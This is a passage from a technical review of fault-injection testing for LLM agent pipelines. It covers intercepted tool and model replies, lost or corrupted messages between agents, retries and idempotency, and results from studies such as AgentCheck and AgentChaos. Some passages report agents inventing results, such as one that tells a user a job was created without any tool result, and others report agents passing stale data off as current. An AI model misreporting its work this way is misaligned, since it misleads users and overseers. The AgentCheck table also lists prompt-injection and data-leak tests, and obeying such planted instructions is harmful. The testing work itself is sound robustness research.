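Molly assumes that a run which succeeds under certain faults will always succeed under them. Alvaro and Tymon, in *Abstracting the Geniuses Away from Failure Testing* (2017), call this a shortcoming and suggest probabilistic models instead. At Netflix, the team applied each set of faults to several requests and recorded a bug only if more than 75% failed. That threshold would miss some serious faults in agents. For example, if a fault cuts an agent's success rate from 80% to 40%, only 60% of the faulted runs fail. Each candidate set of faults therefore needs its own comparison with clean runs.

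### When an agent replies wrongly

Alvaro leaves Byzantine failures, such as wrong replies, out of the method, which is a large omission for language agents. Silencing an agent can only remove support for the right answer, whereas a wrong reply can also add support for a wrong answer, and the lineage of the right answer doesn't record that added support.

Suppose agent B misreads a page and reports 1999 while agent C reports 2000. If the tester silences agent A, each year has one vote and the user gets no answer, which is a loss of liveness. If the tester instead makes A report 1999, the false year has two votes and reaches the user, which is a silent failure.

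A repair for silence may do nothing about wrong replies. If the pipeline's builder adds a standby planner that takes over when the main planner sends nothing, silencing the main planner no longer prevents the answer, so that fault drops off the list of minimal sets. But if the main planner asks the wrong question, such as when construction ended, the standby never starts because the main planner has not gone silent. Three careful researchers then report 1999, and the verifier counts three votes for the wrong answer.

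Alvaro and Tymon argue that a component sees another's fault as an explicit error, a corrupted response or a delay. Unit tests, which check one component at a time, can cover the first two, so they argue that injecting delays alone would find most fault-tolerance bugs. This is plausible when a corrupted response breaks a fixed format, but not in a pipeline where a wrong answer such as "1999" is still a well-formed year. The six minimal sets are still useful starting points, but the tester should inject wrong replies there as well as missing ones. Each researcher also needs a test on its own, even though the pipeline can still work when that researcher doesn't reply.

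### Comparing injected faults with real failures

Such faults may not resemble what goes wrong in practice. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) developed a taxonomy of failures called MAST from 150 traces, which are step-by-step records of runs. They then used a language model to label more than 1,600 traces from seven frameworks according to MAST. The table gives each failure mode's share of the failures, as Meiklejohn lists them, beside a rough match from MAS-FIRE.

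| Observed failure | Share | Closest injected fault |
|---|---|---|
| *System design* | | |
| Repeats steps | 15.7% | Message cycle, lost memory |
| Does not know when to stop | 12.4% | None |
| Disobeys the task | 11.8% | Loss of critical information |
| Loses conversation history | 2.8% | Lost memory |
| Disobeys its role | 1.5% | Ambiguous role |
| *Between agents* | | |
| Acts against its own reasoning | 13.2% | Wrong tool, wrong parameter value |
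| Drifts off the task | 7.4% | None |
| Fails to ask for clarification | 6.8% | Vague wording |
| Restarts the conversation | 2.2% | Lost memory |
| Ignores another agent's input | 1.9% | None |
| Withholds information | 0.85% | Loss of critical information |
| *Verification* | | |
| Checks wrongly | 9.1% | Blind trust |
| Checks too little or not at all | 8.2% | Blind trust |
| Stops too early | 6.2% | None |

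About 28% of the failures fall under MAST modes that have no matching injected fault, and most of these concern when to stop. Two of the injected faults, message storms and misdirected broadcasts, match no MAST mode, and MetaGPT handled both easily. A tester who chose faults because they are simple to program could collect many reassuring results like these.

The percentages are only a rough guide. *Maat* (2026), which describes a system for checking agents' handoffs, omits figures for individual modes because they changed between revisions of the MAST paper. MAST modes also describe failures, and a tester has to choose a cause to inject. For example, an agent may repeat a step because it lost its history, because a tool failed or because its prompt didn't define when the work was done.

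Common modes are not necessarily harmful either. In *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), agents using Gemini 3 Flash repeated steps in 71% of successful runs and 59% of failed ones. Incorrect verification was much more strongly associated with failure, appearing in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. Part of that difference may come from the labelling, since a labeller who knows the final answer is wrong will tend to blame the check that missed the error. Injecting a faulty check and comparing the results with clean runs would show how much harm it does.

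The right mix of faults also depends on the system. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) finds that three MAST failure modes, including step repetition, have no counterpart among agents with private contexts. It also adds new modes, such as when an agent has a useful capability that no other agent discovers. *MAESTRO* (2026) finds that different models fail in characteristic ways, so faults chosen from an older model's traces may be a poor fit for a new one.

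One remedy is to collect wrong reports from the pipeline's own clean runs and inject those. A real report that confuses the end of construction with the opening contains the evidence and tone that made the mistake convincing. A sentence that GPT-5-mini wrote on request may be easier or harder to spot than a real mistake.

### Limiting the harm of a test

Injected faults can do damage when agents can send, buy or delete things. Suppose an agent buys a train ticket and the tester drops the shop's confirmation. The agent may try again and buy a second ticket. This test has found a weakness at the cost of one extra ticket, but an agent that deletes files or writes to customers could make a mistake that nobody can undo.

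Simulated tools are the safest choice. A simulated shop should record the order and return a normal confirmation, because a refusal would introduce a second fault. If the test needs a real service, the limits should be set outside the agents, such as a payment card with a low limit, a mail server that delivers only to test addresses, or an account without permission to delete. Forbidding purchases in the prompt is not enough, because the injected fault may lead the agent to ignore the instruction.

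Netflix had no production-scale test environment, so Alvaro and colleagues experimented on live traffic. They attached faults to individual requests from a small fraction of users, which kept the faults out of everyone else's requests. This protection is weaker when agents share memory, because a false claim saved in one run can turn up in another user's run. Some of the Netflix faults also disabled error reporting, and the team learned to count missing reports as failures. For the same reason, a tester's log and stop switch should not depend on any component the test may break.

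In *AGENTOPS01-BP03 Develop test scenarios that accurately capture failures of dependent components*, AWS distinguishes three kinds of fault: broken tools and models, breakdowns in coordination, and disruptions to the business process, such as a late approval. For coordination, AWS recommends simulating handoffs that time out, corrupting the context that one agent passes to another, and triggering simultaneous requests that may interfere with each other. Teams can run these tests in a shared staging environment, which catches new problems sooner, or in a separate chaos environment, which limits the damage from exploratory tests.

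AWS also advises teams to turn each production incident into a permanent test and to block any release that handles failures worse than before. It doesn't specify how many test runs to base that decision on. If a pipeline survives a lost message 80% of the time, a single run of that test will block one release in five even when the pipeline's failure handling hasn't changed.

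## Injecting faults into tools and model calls

An agent calls its tools and its model by sending a request and waiting for a reply, so a tester can inject many faults by changing the reply before it reaches the agent. When researcher C in the Øresund pipeline searches for the bridge's opening year, an interceptor between C and the search tool can delay the results, replace them with an error, cut them short, remove them or change 2000 to 1999. The tester does not change C's prompt or the search tool itself.

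### Intercepting a reply

In an early design, Iannillo (2025), in *ChaosLLM*, wrapped each tool of a single agent in a thin layer of code that could refuse a call, delay the reply, never reply or return a wrong value. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, went on to build MCP-Injector. It works with any agent that calls tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard interface. Each call passes through four steps:

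1. Observe: the interceptor reads the tool's name and the arguments, such as C's search terms.
2. Decide: it picks a fault, or none, from a schedule with a fixed random seed.
3. Act: it forwards the call and alters the real reply, or it answers in the tool's place.
4. Record: it logs the fault.

The tester should also record the original reply, the altered reply and C's next action. C may repeat the search, reword it, try another tool, report that it found nothing or give a year anyway.

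| Fault | What C receives | Does C see an error? |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | The right results, late | Only if the wait exceeds a time limit |
| Hang | Nothing | Only if there is a time limit |
| Refusal | An error code, such as 503 for an unavailable service | Yes |
| Truncation | The first part of the results | Sometimes |
| Empty reply | A valid list with no results | No |
| False reply | A well-formed page that gives 1999 | No |

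When a tool changes something, the effect of an injected fault depends on when the interceptor acts. If it blocks a payment request, no money moves, but if it forwards the request and drops the reply, the money has already moved. The agent sees the same timeout in both cases.

The tester also chooses how long a fault lasts. A fault that affects one call tests whether the agent retries, while a fault that lasts for the whole run tests whether it finds another way or reports that it can't complete the task. To get a realistic mix of faults, Iannillo and colleagues classified 57,240 discussion threads from 1,774 public repositories of MCP tools. In their mix, 71% of faults are explicit errors, 19% are wrong or malformed content, and 10% are delays and hangs. About 91% of the faults are permanent. People are more likely to report persistent problems, so Iannillo and colleagues treat the mix as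 a stress test, not an estimate of everyday failure rates.

Many injectors give every tool call the same chance of a fault, as *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) does. At 10% per call, a task with two calls has a 19% chance of at least one fault, and a task with ten has a 65% chance. An agent that calls its tools more often will therefore look more fragile, unless the tester injects the fault at a fixed point or reports how many faults each agent received.

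### Visible errors and plausible wrong data

ChaosLLM already pointed to the most consistent result in this field, which is that agents handle obviously bad tool output better than slightly wrong values. Iannillo gave GPT-4, a smaller version of GPT-4, and o3 five simple tasks, such as splitting a restaurant bill. When the tool returned obvious garbage, the agent still answered correctly in 37 of 45 runs, usually by ignoring the tool. When the tool returned a slightly wrong value, the agent answered correctly in only 20 runs and gave a wrong answer without any warning in 24.

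*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) measured the difference in October with newer models and longer tasks. Six models (Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3, each with and without extended reasoning) worked on 24 tasks in simulated environments such as a file system and a trading service. Each faulted run contained one fault: a timeout, a missing tool, a renamed parameter or a wrong value in the right format, such as a number off by 20 to 60%.

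Agents treated the reply as a problem in 91.3% of runs with an explicit error and 58.8% of runs with a wrong value. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of clean runs, in which the call had succeeded, so some of the reports in the wrong-value runs were probably about something else. Detection rates for the three explicit errors were within one percentage point of each other, even though the errors need different repairs. The agents seem to respond much more to the presence of an error message than to the content of the reply.

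These rates are based on what the agents wrote, so an agent that noticed a wrong value but did not mention it counts as having missed it. A language model labelled each response, and its labels matched a human's in 85.9% of the runs that both judged.

When Kraishan added an instruction to check every result to the prompt for the two Claude models, the detection rate for wrong values did not improve, going from 60.6% to 59.6%.

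Wrong values appeared to do little damage when Kraishan compared the final state of each environment with that of a clean run by the same model. Two clean runs matched 63.3% of the time, and a run with a wrong value matched a clean one 60.4% of the time. Only a missing tool clearly lowered the rate, to 39.9%. But this comparison covers only stored data such as files and bookings, so it misses a false value that the agent reads and passes on to the user, such as a wrong opening year for the Øresund Bridge.

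*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) covered more kinds of fault. Its software records a clean run, then replays it with one tool reply changed. Once the agent departs from the recording, later calls run live. Mazumder and Lia tested five set-ups in July: Gemini 2.5 Flash in two agent programs, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1 mini. For each fault, the table shows how many of the ten scenarios the best and worst set-ups passed, and the mean for all five.

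| Fault | To pass, the agent must | DeepSeek | Llama | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Tool execution* | | | | |
| Timeout | Admit it and invent nothing | 10 | 3 | 8.6 |
| Server error | Report it | 10 | 8 | 9.4 |
| Permission denied | Report it and not work around it | 9 | 5 | 8.8 |
| Changed field names | Detect the mismatch | 10 | 10 | 10.0 |
| *Data quality* | | | | |
| Stale data | Point out that it may be out of date | 5 | 4 | 5.0 |
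| Contradictory data | Acknowledge the conflict | 7 | 7 | 5.2 |
| Answer to another question | Detect the mismatch | 8 | 1 | 4.6 |
| Empty result | Not treat it as a negative finding | 9 | 1 | 4.2 |
| *Security* | | | | |
| Hidden instruction in a reply | Not obey it | 10 | 10 | 10.0 |
| Hidden instruction in a tool's description | Not obey it | 9 | 10 | 9.2 |
| Invented fact | Not repeat it | 10 | 10 | 9.8 |
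| Instruction to leak data | Not send the data | 8 | 8 | 7.8 |

The data-quality faults produce no error code, and every set-up did worse on them than on any other group of faults. In one scenario, a user asks for India's current population, and the tool returns the 2011 census figure of 1.21 billion and its year. Three of the five set-ups presented that figure as current. Mazumder and Lia wrote the data-quality scenarios themselves and advise readers to treat the finding as a hypothesis, but it agrees with Kraishan's result on different tasks.

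They also wrapped Llama's tools in code that retries a failed call. Llama then passed all ten scenarios for each of three faults: timeouts (up from three), server errors (up from five) and denied permissions (up from three). Its score on stale data stayed at three or four out of ten whichever remedy they tried. A retry cannot normally grant a missing permission, so the gain on denied permissions probably arose because the injected fault affected only one call. Small changes in these scores mean little, because Llama passed eight server-error scenarios in the main comparison but only five in the baseline for the retry test.

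An agent that repeats false data may have ignored evidence against it, or may never have seen any. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) separates these cases. In one of its faults, the tool reports that it has changed a flight booking when it hasn't, which the agent can discover by reading the booking again. In 44 of 1,191 runs with several such faults, the agent relied on the false information and the contrary evidence appeared at some point. The evidence appeared before the agent first used the affected fact in 17 of these runs and only afterwards in the other 27.

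The two cases need different repairs. If C reads a single page and reports 1999, the designer could require a second source. If C has already read another page that gives 2000, a second source won't help, and C needs a better way to compare its sources.

### Faults in the model's replies

The interceptor can also sit between the agents and their model. AgentChaos' *Evaluate agent robustness before deployment* (2026) presents an open-source tool that intercepts model calls at the level of HTTP, the protocol software uses to reach hosted models. The tool replaces the function that sends the requests, so the agents' own code stays unchanged.

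Of the 65 fault configurations, 48 combine one of six basic faults with one of two targets and one of four schedules. The faults are a server error, a timeout, an empty reply, a reply cut to 30% of its length, garbled characters and the wrong format. Each can affect the text of a reply or the tool call inside it, and each can occur once, on every call, on 30% of calls at random or on the first three calls. Nine more configurations vary the position of the fault, and eight imitate particular incidents, such as a cache that returns the previous reply.

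The developers tested five agent systems with four models, all of which are now less capable than the best models. The table shows the average drop in score, in percentage points, across the fault configurations for four of the systems on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems.

| System | Design | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Seed-1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MapCoder | Pipeline of planner, coder and debugger | 48.6 | 49.3 | 46.5 | 46.8 |
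| MAD | Debate | 24.2 | 18.3 | 17.7 | 19.1 |
| AutoGen | Conversation between coder and executor | 19.4 | 21.4 | 15.4 | 20.0 |
| EvoMAC | Repeated revision by several agents | 18.5 | 23.5 | 19.9 | 20.6 |

In AgentChaos's results, MapCoder is the most fragile system with all four models, by at least 24 points, but the order of the other three systems depends on the model. Of those three, EvoMAC loses the least with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the most with every other model. These results only partly support the paper's claim that the robustness ranking is identical for all four models, and its conclusion that architecture, not model capability, determines robustness.

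MapCoder's large losses fit the MAS-FIRE result that linear workflows degrade more than closed loops. This comparison is fairer because all four systems attempted the same problems. The developers also rebuilt every system on one framework with a common set of tools, according to the project's code repository, IntelligentDDS's *AgentChaos*. The results therefore reflect the systems' designs and may not hold for the published software, which can have its own retries and checks.

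The fifth system, Mini-SE, is a single agent that repairs software. It lost only 0.87 points on SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult programming tasks. This does not show that single agents are more robust, because Mini-SE attempted different tasks, and if an agent solves few tasks even without injected faults, its score cannot fall by much.

Truncated replies did the most harm of the six basic faults, although a server error or a timeout looks more severe. Software usually detects an error code or a timeout and tries again, but a truncated plan is still text, so the next agent carries on with it. A single fault early in a run lowered pipeline systems' scores by up to 83.9 points, presumably because every later stage depended on the damaged step.

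Truncation was also the hardest fault to diagnose. AgentChaos reports that existing diagnosis methods, applied to the records of faulted runs, named the right type of fault less than 53% of the time and the right step less than 56% of the time. For truncation, accuracy was 4.3%. A truncated reply in a log looks much like a poor answer, and developers tend to blame the model for it.

Ordinary code can easily catch some truncation, because hosted models usually return a field that gives the reason a reply ended, such as reaching the length limit. AgentChaos has a separate configuration that cuts the text and also sets this field to "length", so its plain truncation fault probably leaves the field showing a normal ending. A tester should try both faults, because a check of the field would catch only the one that sets it to "length".

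AgentChaos is less informative about false content. Garbled characters lowered performance by less than seven points, but they are easy to recognise, and only a few of the 65 configurations insert plausible but outdated or ambiguous values. The results therefore don't show whether a truncated reply does more harm than a plausible but false one.

### Reflection, reasoning and model size

In ReliabilityBench, Gupta compared two agent designs and found that the more sophisticated one coped worse with faults. A ReAct agent repeatedly reasons, calls a tool and reads the result. A Reflexion agent also writes a critique of its failed attempts before it tries again. With faults on 15 to 20% of tool calls, ReAct's success rate fell by 7.5 points and Reflexion's by 10. ReAct recovered from 38 of 47 faults (80.9%) with an average of 1.2 extra tool calls, and Reflexion recovered from 35 of 52 (67.3%)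 with an average of 1.8.

Gupta suggests that reflection may amplify faults, but if both designs recovered equally well, a gap this large would still occur by chance about one time in eight. The evidence for a difference between fault types is weaker still. The success rate was 98.75% with timeouts, 97.5% with partial replies and 93.75% with rate limits, where a service refuses requests because it has received too many. Each figure comes from 80 runs, so the best and worst differ by only four runs.

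Extended reasoning did not help overall in Kraishan's experiment. The reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 points less often than their non-reasoning counterparts and changed their next action 10.4 points more often, with no clear difference in recovery. Qwen3 showed both effects most clearly.

To test the effect of model size, Iannillo and colleagues ran two open models of the same family, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, on 25 tasks in three agent programs. Injecting faults lowered the average task-completion score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. The agents probably could not have earned many of the lost points, because most of the injected faults were permanent.

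The larger model kept no greater share of its fault-free score than the smaller one, but the estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 39 percentage points worse to 37 points better. The larger model was also hardly better at these tasks without faults, scoring 8.37 against 8.13. In this experiment, therefore, more parameters did not bring fault tolerance within this model family, but a more capable model might still do better.

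Other results suggest that the choice of model does matter for silent faults. In AgentCheck, with both models running in the same kind of agent program, DeepSeek V4 Pro passed 29 of the 40 data-quality scenarios and Llama 3.3 70B passed 13. None of these experiments used today's strongest models, which may notice more of these faults.

### Retries and lost confirmations

Retrying is the standard response to a timeout, but if only the confirmation was lost, a retry can repeat the action, as with the second train ticket. Not retrying is also risky. If an agent tries to pay a €40 invoice, receives no confirmation and assumes that the payment went through, it will be wrong if the request itself was lost.

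Engineers make retries safe by making requests idempotent, so that repeating a request has no further effect. Closing a support ticket is naturally idempotent because a closed ticket stays closed. Payments need a unique key, which the sender attaches to the request and the service stores with the result. When the same key arrives again, the service returns the stored result without moving any money.

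When retrying a payment, a conventional program resends the same request, but an agent may rewrite it with a different description or a new idempotency key. The service will then treat it as a second payment. Code outside the model should therefore assign the key and reuse it for every attempt at the same payment.

*Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, November 2026) showed that even a perfect idempotency key prevents a second payment without revealing whether the first one happened. If the agent's process crashes after the payment but before recording the confirmation, its records don't show whether the invoice is still open. The software therefore needs a reconciliation step after a restart, in which it asks the payment service whether it holds a payment with that key. If it does, the software records the payment. If it doesn't, the original request may still be on its way, so the software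 should send it again with the same key. If the service doesn't answer, the outcome remains unknown and a person may have to decide what to do.

Xu injected crashes, repeated requests and other faults into software that carries out agents' actions, such as updating a ticket. The full version kept a durable log of actions, used keys and reconciled after crashes. In 200 trials with a crash or a repeated request, it never repeated an action, while each of three simpler versions did so 117 times. Without reconciliation, it still repeated no actions, but it left the outcome unresolved in all 100 trials with a crash after the action.

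The full version of the protection handled about a seventh as many actions per second as the simplest one. It also required a stored record before marking an action as finished, so 75 of 100 trials stayed unresolved when Xu made record writes fail. Xu used prerecorded model replies instead of running a model during the trials. The experiment therefore tests the software around the agent but doesn't show what a live agent does when it learns that an outcome is unknown.

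A tester can use a simulated payment service to block the payment request in one run and drop the confirmation in another. Each run should end with exactly one payment and a log that matches the service's own records.

### How an error reaches the agent

A conventional program handles a 503 error as its programmer chose, but an agent can respond differently to the same error text depending on where it appears in the conversation. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) studied this with 13 open models of 3 to 70 billion parameters. It divided errors by the right response: repeat the call, correct it, or stop and tell the user. Some errors, such as a missing file, have no single right response.

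They then varied how the error was delivered. It could stay inside the tool's reply, or the software could restate it in a new message in the user's role. The failed call could stay in the context or be removed. Some versions added a sentence of guidance, such as one saying that the failure was temporary and a retry should work. To isolate the effect of delivery, they compared versions with identical guidance at the same point in a run, on software that gives the same output every time.

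When a temporary error was left in the tool's reply without guidance, five of six models with 7 to 35 billion parameters retried the call in at most 37% of cases, and one of the five never retried. Removing the failed call caused Llama models to make severe mistakes about when to stop. Keeping the call and adding a new user message avoided these mistakes, but no delivery method was best for every model.

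The same approach, with guidance included, raised success on the explicit errors in ToolMaze, a benchmark of tool failures, by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion. It brought no measurable gain on Kraishan's tasks, perhaps partly because the software detects failures by checking for error flags and error text, which a plausible wrong value doesn't contain.

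Advice to an agent can also be wrong. Woo and colleagues point out that an action may succeed despite a timeout, so advising an agent to retry after a lost payment confirmation could cause a second payment. The advice should depend on whether the call is safe to repeat, which the tool's designer can determine more reliably than the model can.

The form of an error is part of the injected fault. One injector may raise an exception that the agent's software handles by retrying the call before the model receives anything, while another may write "timeout" into the tool's reply. The same agent can pass one test and fail the other, so the tester should imitate the real tool's behaviour and record the exact text that reached the model.

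### Invented results and workarounds

Engineers usually expect a conventional component to stop or return an error when its input is missing, but an agent can produce a fluent answer without it. In one AgentCheck scenario, Mazumder and Lia made a tool time out while checking the format of a schedule for automatic jobs. Llama told the user that the schedule was valid and that it had created the job, although it had received no result. DeepSeek behaved much more like a conventional component when they denied it permission to write a file. It investigated for several steps and then reported that it lacked permission.

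Agents can also work around a fault, which is harder to judge because the answer may be right. In ChaosLLM, every correct answer in the runs with a hanging tool came from an agent that never called that tool and worked out the answer itself. This works for a restaurant bill but not for today's date. When the date tool was unreachable, some agents assumed the year was 2023.

An agent that works around a tool by answering from memory can look fault-tolerant. Iannillo and colleagues describe a run in which an agent converted units from memory. The language model that judged the run gave it 9.8 out of 10 for fulfilling the task and 1.2 for its use of tools. Iannillo and colleagues found 27 plausible answers with no supporting evidence from tools among 450 faulted runs, but also 21 among 450 clean ones, so faults were not the main cause. In 17 of the 27, the agent had called no tool, so no fault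 could have reached it.

The same behavior can make the vote in the Øresund pipeline unreliable. If the search tool fails for A, B and C and all three run on the same model, they may all report the same year from memory. The verifier would then count three votes for a year that none of them had looked up.

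## Losing, cutting and corrupting messages between agents

Even when researcher C finds the right year and reports it correctly, the verifier may receive nothing, half of the report or a different year. Owotogbe's (2025) doctoral proposal, *Assessing and Enhancing the Robustness of LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Through Chaos Engineering*, is an early outline of how to study such faults. Owotogbe plans to simulate agent failures and communication delays, and then develop criteria for certifying agent systems in audits at Deloitte. The proposal reports a literature review but no fault experiments, and Owotogbe expects to finish the project by December 2028.

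In October 2026, Zhou and colleagues published the largest set of measurements so far, from more than 29,000 runs. Their 100 tasks came from five domains: a web shop, website administration, a Reddit-style forum, software repair (SWE-bench) and office work (TheAgentCompany). They tested DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-9B, none of which is among today's strongest models.

### Arrival and meaning

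Conventional networks protect a message in two main ways. The sender attaches a checksum, a number computed from the message's contents, and the receiver recomputes it to detect damage. The receiver also returns an acknowledgement to confirm that the message arrived.

*End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) explains why applications cannot rely on a network's own error checks or acknowledgements. One network at MIT checked packets on each hop between gateways, but not while they sat in a gateway's memory. A faulty gateway swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes, which damaged source files of an operating system. The owners had to compare the files by hand with old listings. The ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet, acknowledged every delivery, but applications needed to know whether the receiving program had acted on the message. The paper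 concludes that the application must check the end result itself, for example by reading a copied file back from disk and comparing its checksum with the original's.

Checksums and acknowledgements can prove that a message arrived intact, but not that it still means what its author meant. Suppose agent C reports that builders finished the bridge in 1999 and that it opened in 2000, but C's software cuts the report after the first clause to fit a length limit. If the software computes the checksum after the cut, every later check succeeds even though the opening date is missing. A conventional program would often reject a record with a missing field, but a language model can mistake half a report for a complete one.

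### From the network to the answer

Zhou and colleagues trace a communication fault through four stages.

| Stage | What the tester looks for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Source | A disturbance in the network or the agents' software | A connection closes while C's report is on its way |
| Symptom | What the receiving agent gets | The verifier gets the first half of the report |
| Consequence | A change in the pipeline's state or behaviour | The verifier counts a vote for 1999 |
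| Outcome | Success or failure of the task | The user gets the wrong year |

Researchers compiled 20 kinds of fault source and seven kinds of symptom from communication standards and earlier research, then disturbed the network in 3,600 runs to see which sources led to which symptoms. They recorded no symptom in 36.0% of the runs. A fixed delay caused a late message in 58.3% of the runs that used it and a timeout in the rest. Lost packets, reset connections and temporary splits in the network also caused timeouts. Corrupted packets never led an agent to accept corrupted text, probably because lower layers of the network discarded them. Software retries produced duplicate messages, but duplicated packets did not.

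A tester who disturbs only the network will therefore spend many runs testing the network's own defences. Zhou and colleagues injected symptoms directly in their main experiment. Their results show what happens once a fault reaches an agent, but not how often one does. Communication problems made up only 2.6% of the issues in *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). One developer reported an agent that occasionally sent malformed messages to the others, and another reported a network failure between agents. Developers can only report what they notice, so the 2.6% figure probably understates silent faults.

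Of the 15,882 faults that reached their target in the main experiment, 89.4% had a recorded consequence and 80.2% ended in task failure. 1,457 runs succeeded despite a recorded consequence. The failure rate varied less by kind of fault than by topology. Across kinds of fault, it ranged from 73.4% for timeouts to 85.5% for partial messages, whereas two topologies failed about 97% of the time and the third failed 47% of the time.

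### Three injection points within a run

Zhou and colleagues injected faults at three points: requests, observations and evidence handoffs. A request carries an instruction or a tool call, such as the planner's question to C. An observation returns a result, such as C's search results. An evidence handoff passes finished findings to the agent that checks them or makes the decision, such as C's report to the verifier.

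They built three topologies. The sequential pipeline runs from a planner to a worker, a verifier and a decision agent. In the hierarchical one, a supervisor delegates to the worker, receives the evidence and decides. The flat one is the sequential pipeline plus a direct line that carries a copy of the worker's evidence to the decision agent.

The effect of the injection point is clearest in the website administration tasks (Admin). The table gives percentage success rates after one message is lost, for DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.8-27B in that order. It includes only runs whose matched clean run succeeded.

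| Topology | Lost request | Lost observation | Lost handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 91 / 72 / 56 | 72 / 76 / 35 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| Hierarchical | 95 / 75 / 55 | 63 / 75 / 35 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| Flat | 87 / 75 / 55 | 76 / 79 / 35 | 94 / 96 / 100 |

Admin agents work in a loop, calling a tool, reading the result and calling another, so they can often replace a lost observation. Zhou and colleagues examined 110 DeepSeek runs that lost an observation in the sequential and hierarchical pipelines. Of these, 82 later received a table of data, and 74 of the 82 succeeded. The 28 runs that received no later table all failed. The loop is over by the time of the handoff. In the 110 matched runs that lost the handoff, no agent called a tool again, and the pipelines had no other way to deliver the existing evidence.

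In the forum, software and office tasks, no run recovered from a lost request or observation, because no later step collected the information again. Flat pipelines that lost a handoff still had success rates of 43% to 100% in these tasks, depending on the domain and model, but 0% to 53% in the web shop. Testing the loss of one message is therefore little help in predicting the effect of losing another message in the same pipeline, or the same message in a different task.

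Work on single agents suggests the same. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models by removing information, adding irrelevant information or making information false in four places: the user's request, the written procedures, the context carried over from earlier work and the descriptions of tools. Disturbances in the same place were more likely to harm the same tasks than disturbances of the same kind in different places. Disturbing the procedures did the most damage in one benchmark, and disturbing the user's request did the most in the other. This ranking is uncertain because each benchmark contributed only 25 tasks and the breakdown by place covers only five of the ten models.

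The task also determines which kind of message damage causes the most failures. In Zhou and colleagues' flat pipeline, corrupted evidence made 99.6% of web-shop runs fail but only 3.1% of software runs. Partial evidence made 53.0% of web-shop runs and 100% of software runs fail. Some of this contrast comes from the scoring, which counts a right answer as a failure if it lacks evidence the task requires.

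### A second path for the evidence

Across all the faults in the main experiment, the flat pipeline succeeded in 53.0% of runs, the sequential one in 3.3% and the hierarchical one in 3.2%. When the fault removed the handoff, switching from sequential to flat turned 584 failed runs into successes and caused no new failures, raising the success rate by 66.5 percentage points. When the fault corrupted the handoff instead, the gain was 42.3 points. In that case, the decision agent in the flat pipeline received both a correct copy and a corrupted one, and it did not always use the correct one.

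For faults in requests and observations, the topologies differed by less than 0.7 points. The direct line starts after the worker has produced its evidence, so it cannot help if the worker never received the request. It carries a copy from before the interceptor acts, which gives the flat pipeline a second path for the message that the tester removes. Five of the six faults in the main experiment affected the handoff. If Zhou and colleagues had injected mostly lost requests, they would have found almost no difference between the topologies.

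The result supports giving information redundant paths, but not flat organisation in general. In the sequential pipeline, losing the handoff is enough to prevent the answer, so the handoff alone is a minimal set in the terms of lineage-driven fault injection. The flat pipeline has a second path to the answer, so a fault must break both paths to prevent it.

Zhou and colleagues also compared changing the topology with changing the model across 1,408 matched cases. Switching to the flat topology recovered 19.3% to 27.0% of failures, while switching the model recovered 0.2% to 4.5%. The small effect of switching models is unsurprising when a message is lost and the receiver cannot request it again.

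The choice of model matters far more when the receiving agent can ask follow-up questions. *Beyond Perfect Teammates* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) tested 13 models on 1,000 tasks in which a main agent had to collect facts from other agents. In each faulted version, one of those other agents ignored the first request, left out a needed detail or answered about the wrong context, such as by giving a clearance from April when the task needed the one from March. The main agent could always get the right information by asking a follow-up question. The table shows the accuracy of five models as percentages.

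| Main agent's model | No fault | No reply | Incomplete reply | Wrong context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.7 | 95.8 | 95.7 | 90.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.7 | 97.4 | 77.0 | 45.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 92.6 | 89.3 | 73.8 | 14.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 77.5 | 76.1 | 47.5 | 7.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 34.4 | 31.1 | 24.0 | 9.0 |

Most models handled a missing reply by asking again. A plausible answer to the wrong question was much harder to handle. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 were almost equally accurate without faults, but when given such an answer, GPT-5.6 Sol followed up in 46.6% of runs and Claude Opus 5 in 90.8%.

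Zhou and colleagues' experiment used both Qwen models from the table and an earlier version of its DeepSeek model. All three handle wrong-context replies badly, so comparing them was unlikely to show a large benefit from changing the model.

Huang and colleagues also tried telling the main agent which reply was faulty and what to do about it. With wrong-context replies, four of the six models then came close to the accuracy they had without faults. This suggests that these four could repair the problem but had not noticed it or had not known how to respond. The other two stayed far below their fault-free accuracy even with the instructions.

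### Silent message faults

Zhou and colleagues call a failure silent if the run continued after the fault with no immediate rejection or stop, and then failed. This definition is slightly looser than requiring that no step ever reported an error. Of the 8,335 failures with complete detection records, 20.7% were silent, though the rate varied greatly with the fault.

| Fault | Silent share of failures |
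|---|---|
| Partial evidence | 76.2% |
| Corrupted evidence | 26.3% |
| Old message in place of the current one | 10.0% |
| Lost request | 2.3% |
| Lost evidence handoff | 0% |
| Missed deadline | 0% |

A missing message usually stops the next step, which makes the fault noticeable, but agents tend to continue with a partial message, as they did with AgentChaos's truncated replies. Partial evidence alone accounted for 69.6% of the silent failures, although some of those runs may have given the right answer without the required support.

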